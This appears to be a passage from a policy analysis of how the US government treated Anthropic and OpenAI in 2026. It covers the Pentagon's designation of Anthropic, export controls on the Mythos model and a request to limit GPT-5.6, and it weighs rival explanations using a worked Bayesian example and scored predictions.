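| Designation of Anthropic | Loss of Claude for the Pentagon; two lawsuits | Hard, after the public quarrel | The NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos | The Pentagon, when it negotiates with other suppliers |
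| Executive Order 14409 | Little money; a dispute among Trump's allies | Easy, by another order | Commerce imposed export controls ten days later | Officials who want to look both careful and friendly to industry |
| June export controls | Some trust among allies and foreign customers | Easy, by letter | The NSA reportedly kept using an older Mythos model | Officials who want developers to consult them |
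| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Very little | Easy; it ended within two weeks | The White House denied approving the later release | The same officials, and OpenAI's rivals |

The June controls caused the government some trouble abroad. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that it is never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. But the AI policy analyst Anton Leicht told Axios that no other country was close enough in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. If he is right, the administration could annoy its allies with little consequence.

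Money for testing would have been a much more convincing signal, but the administration has spent little on it. CAISI has at most $15 million a year and needs $84 million to do what Trump's AI plan asks of it, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The order also relies on CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget.

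Asking who gains helps in judging officials' own interpretations. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic's rivals, and Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, called them a "counter statement" by the industry, according to Axios' *Behind Washington's AI safety pivot* (2026). Michael wanted Anthropic to look isolated. The rivals could profit from the contracts, so signing them doesn't show that they agreed with him about the dispute.

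### Four readings of American conduct

Analysts have explained the government's conduct in 2026 as a security strategy, a bargaining tactic, a fight between factions or a series of reactions to events. Most combine at least two of these explanations.

Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) makes the fullest case that the Trump administration followed a deliberate security strategy. The paper, by researchers in Shanghai, describes three steps. Trump removed Biden's rules in January 2025. Later that year he began to direct computing power and data towards national goals, notably through the Genesis Mission, which pools the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal datasets. In 2026 the security agencies started to intervene in how companies deploy models. The researchers think the result is a light burden on industry combined with strong control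 wherever military, intelligence or cyber capabilities are at stake.

This would explain why the same president could both attack regulation and restrict models, but a strategy described so broadly could fit almost any mixture of loose and strict measures. The Fudan researchers also report tension between the Commerce Department, which worried about capabilities leaking, and the NSA, which wanted to use them. They call Memorandum 11's limits on military AI "more of a policy posture than a credible political commitment".

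RUSI describes a similar shift without assuming a plan. It calls the shift "securitisation", in which officials recast an issue as an existential threat and so justify exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers. RUSI also thinks the government singled out Anthropic as a public example of what it could do, which is closer to the bargaining explanation.

If the signals reflect a strategy, the government can be expected to treat equally capable models alike, get its agencies to cooperate, and pay for the experts it needs.

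Some analysts read the restrictions as a **bargaining tactic**, with threats meant to extract concessions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* stresses that the June order came after Anthropic refused a request to pause the model's release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the order an implicit threat to every future frontier model. Its main evidence is that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later and publicly said it did so at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch.

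The Trump administration's request that OpenAI limit its next model release is well documented, but it is less clear whether OpenAI agreed because of how Anthropic was treated. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before Anthropic withdrew its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026), so OpenAI might have agreed anyway. If the bargaining reading is right, we would expect officials to threaten companies that refuse their requests and to stop once they get what they want.

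Mint's *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a fight between factions. It reports that Vice President JD Vance told AI executives on an April call that he feared cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was warning bankers about Mythos. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, led the response and frustrated colleagues who wanted more say. David Sacks thought people were wrongly treating the model as an "existential threat".

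Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, add that the government had no reliable process for settling these disagreements, so policy depended on whoever had spoken to Trump last. The Brennan Center also worries about the influence of people outside the government, since Sacks had left his White House post by then and AI companies had donated to Trump's causes. If these analysts are right, we can expect agencies to contradict each other and policy to change when someone gets through to the president.

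**Reactions to events.** Leicht, in *Locked Down*, calls the government's moves "neither Machiavellian nor malicious" and describes them as scrambles that officials often half reverse. He thinks they still add up because each one leaves the state with a bit more control. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* says the White House was "playing it by ear" when it asked Anthropic to limit access to Mythos in the spring. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* argues, much as Nelson does, that the government was already steering AI, but adds that it had no strategy for doing so. If these accounts are right, measures should come soon after a shock and loosen as the alarm fades.

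Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the volatility in US policy to competing worries: China's access to the technology, uncertainty about what the models can do, and distrust between the government and the companies it needs.

### Checking the readings against the record

| Reading | Anthropic stayed in use after the designation | The order's review period fell from 90 days to 30 | Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days |
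|---|---|---|---|
| Security strategy | Surprising, unless exemptions were part of the plan | Possible, as a compromise with speed | Expected if Anthropic had fixed the risk |
| Bargaining | Expected only while talks continued | Doesn't bear on it much | Expected once Anthropic made commitments |
| Factions | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| Reaction to events | Expected once Mythos appeared | Surprising so soon after Mythos | Expected once the alarm faded |

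Factions within the government best explain the continued use of Anthropic's models, though events also contributed. On 1 May, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) described the White House moving towards a truce with the company because it needed Mythos. Six days later, Michael said he saw no resolution "at the Department of War". Tillipman, the procurement scholar, told Axios that other agencies seek exemptions when they don't want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon". A deliberate strategy could reasonably treat a supplier as unreliable for weapons but excellent at finding software flaws, but it would have called for a narrower exclusion.

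The order's history is even harder to explain as strategy. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Sacks's phone call came on the morning of the planned May signing, "unbeknownst to anybody", as one official put it. The White House cancelled the signing about three hours before it was due to start, when some chief executives were already flying to Washington. According to the Brennan Center, Sacks dropped his opposition when the review period was cut to 30 days. His argument about losing ground to China may have been sincere, and even correct, but a president with a settled strategy would have considered it before inviting the executives.

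The end of the June controls is weaker evidence, because every reading can explain it. Anthropic's new classifier fits the strategy reading, while Lutnick's conditions on future releases had little to do with the jailbreak and look more like the result of bargaining. The outcome would have been more revealing if he had kept the controls after Anthropic fixed the problem, or lifted them without asking for anything.

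Chip policy also helps test whether the government is following a security strategy. In Schneider (2026), *Emergency Pod*, guest Chris McGuire objected that Canadians could not use Anthropic's models while loopholes allowed chips to go to China. He somewhat overstated this, since none of the chips that the Commerce Department had approved by 11 May had shipped by then, but a government worried mainly about Chinese capabilities would be unlikely to start by restricting Canadians. The department's November rule on rented chips fits a security strategy much better.

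Later events also make the strategy reading more plausible than it was in June. In September, enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ* relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American testers had finished. An official called this the policy for every new frontier model. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House now controls more of the process, agencies should contradict each other less often, and outsiders will find it harder to tell a technical finding from a political one.

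The record from April to July looks mostly like factions reacting to events. Officials may have developed something closer to a strategy since then, in which case analysts who disagreed in June were partly describing different stages of the same policy.

### How two signals can cancel out

An observer can use Bayes' rule to combine conflicting evidence. The observer starts with a probability for each explanation, then adjusts it according to how likely each explanation made the evidence. The numbers here are invented. "Hostile" means the government mainly wants to damage Anthropic, not just to win a contract term or reduce a security risk.

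In a hypothetical group of 200 governments, 100 are hostile to a company and 100 are not, so the starting odds are even. If a hostile government has a 0.8 chance of designating the company as a risk and a government that isn't hostile has a 0.3 chance, then 80 hostile governments and 30 others would be expected to issue a designation. An observer who knows only about the designation should put the chance of hostility at 80 out of 110, or 73%.

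Now suppose the government also keeps using the company's model. A hostile government does this with probability 0.2, and any other government with probability 0.7. That leaves 16 of the 80 hostile governments and 21 of the other 30, so the chance that the government is hostile is now 16 out of 37, or about 43%. The two acts nearly cancel out, and the observer is back near even odds.

The result depends heavily on what "continued use" means. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, so even a hostile department would have kept using it for a while. If the chance that a hostile government continues use is 0.6 instead of 0.2, 48 hostile governments remain instead of 16, and the probability of hostility rises to 70%. Analysts should therefore give little weight to agencies that were still removing Claude in April, and much more to the NSA's reported decision to start using Mythos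 after the designation.

The starting point matters too. Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in October 2025, long before the contract dispute became public, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. An observer who took this as a sign of hostility and began at 70% would end at 64% after the designation and the continued use.

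The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) updated his view in this way in June. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, he was glad that the request to OpenAI suggested the policy was not mainly to "murder or cripple Anthropic in particular". In the example, if the government restricts a rival with probability 0.5 when it is hostile to Anthropic and 0.8 when it isn't, seeing a rival restricted lowers the chance of hostility from 43% to 32%. The fall is modest because the two companies were treated differently. OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after refusing a request. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth also publicly celebrated the order to Anthropic, which a purely technical decision would not explain.

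A single probability that the government is hostile also doesn't show disagreement within the government. Hegseth may well be hostile while the NSA, part of his own department, finds the company useful. For a customer deciding whether to buy Claude, it is more useful to ask whether the Pentagon will enforce its ban on them or whether Commerce will restrict the next model. These questions depend on different evidence and could have different answers.

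### Predictions that can now be scored

On 26 May, Frazier and Rozenshtein made some of the most testable predictions. They warned that without an orderly process, the White House would respond to an AI cyber threat with whatever it could "cook up in short order", and would probably overreach. The export order came 17 days later, and they were largely right about its form. They expected the trigger to be something like a released model that exploited unknown flaws at scale, but it was a disputed jailbreak. By then, Trump had also signed the order they wanted, though agencies had not yet built the testing scheme.

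The analysts who called voluntary cooperation "the ceiling" of the administration's frontier AI policy were wrong, because the Commerce Department went well past it in June. That move is consistent with their broader point that policy could change very quickly.

Dean Ball, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that the voluntary testing order would work as an involuntary licensing system. After officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, he declared himself right in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He was right that the developers of the strongest models would feel they needed the government's agreement. According to Axios, the White House says it neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release, but Axios also describes the companies as getting "nods" first. Ball then predicted that officials would refuse every request for a public release until they had a safety standard. That prediction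 failed within weeks. Fable 5 returned on 1 July and GPT-5.6 got clearance for a broad launch about a week later, before the testing framework was finalized in August.

Gartner, a technology research firm, noted in June that no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using, and said it would probably happen again, according to Axios. The GPT-5.6 request only partly fits that prediction, because OpenAI limited the model before launch instead of withdrawing it from customers.

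The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the government's intervention "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), meaning that investors might value AI companies less if officials could delay their best products. So far they haven't. OpenAI's valuation rose by about 47% between July and November. That rise is hard to reconcile with a large and lasting loss of confidence, though the valuation might have risen further without the intervention.

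Other market evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI considered delaying its stock market listing in June, but Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* cites a *New York Times* report that SpaceX's volatile debut had unnerved OpenAI's executives. Chinese open models gained users on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, but Axios links this to customers cutting costs. Share prices on the day of the order would have been a clearer test, but the letter arrived on a Friday after the American markets had closed, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares.
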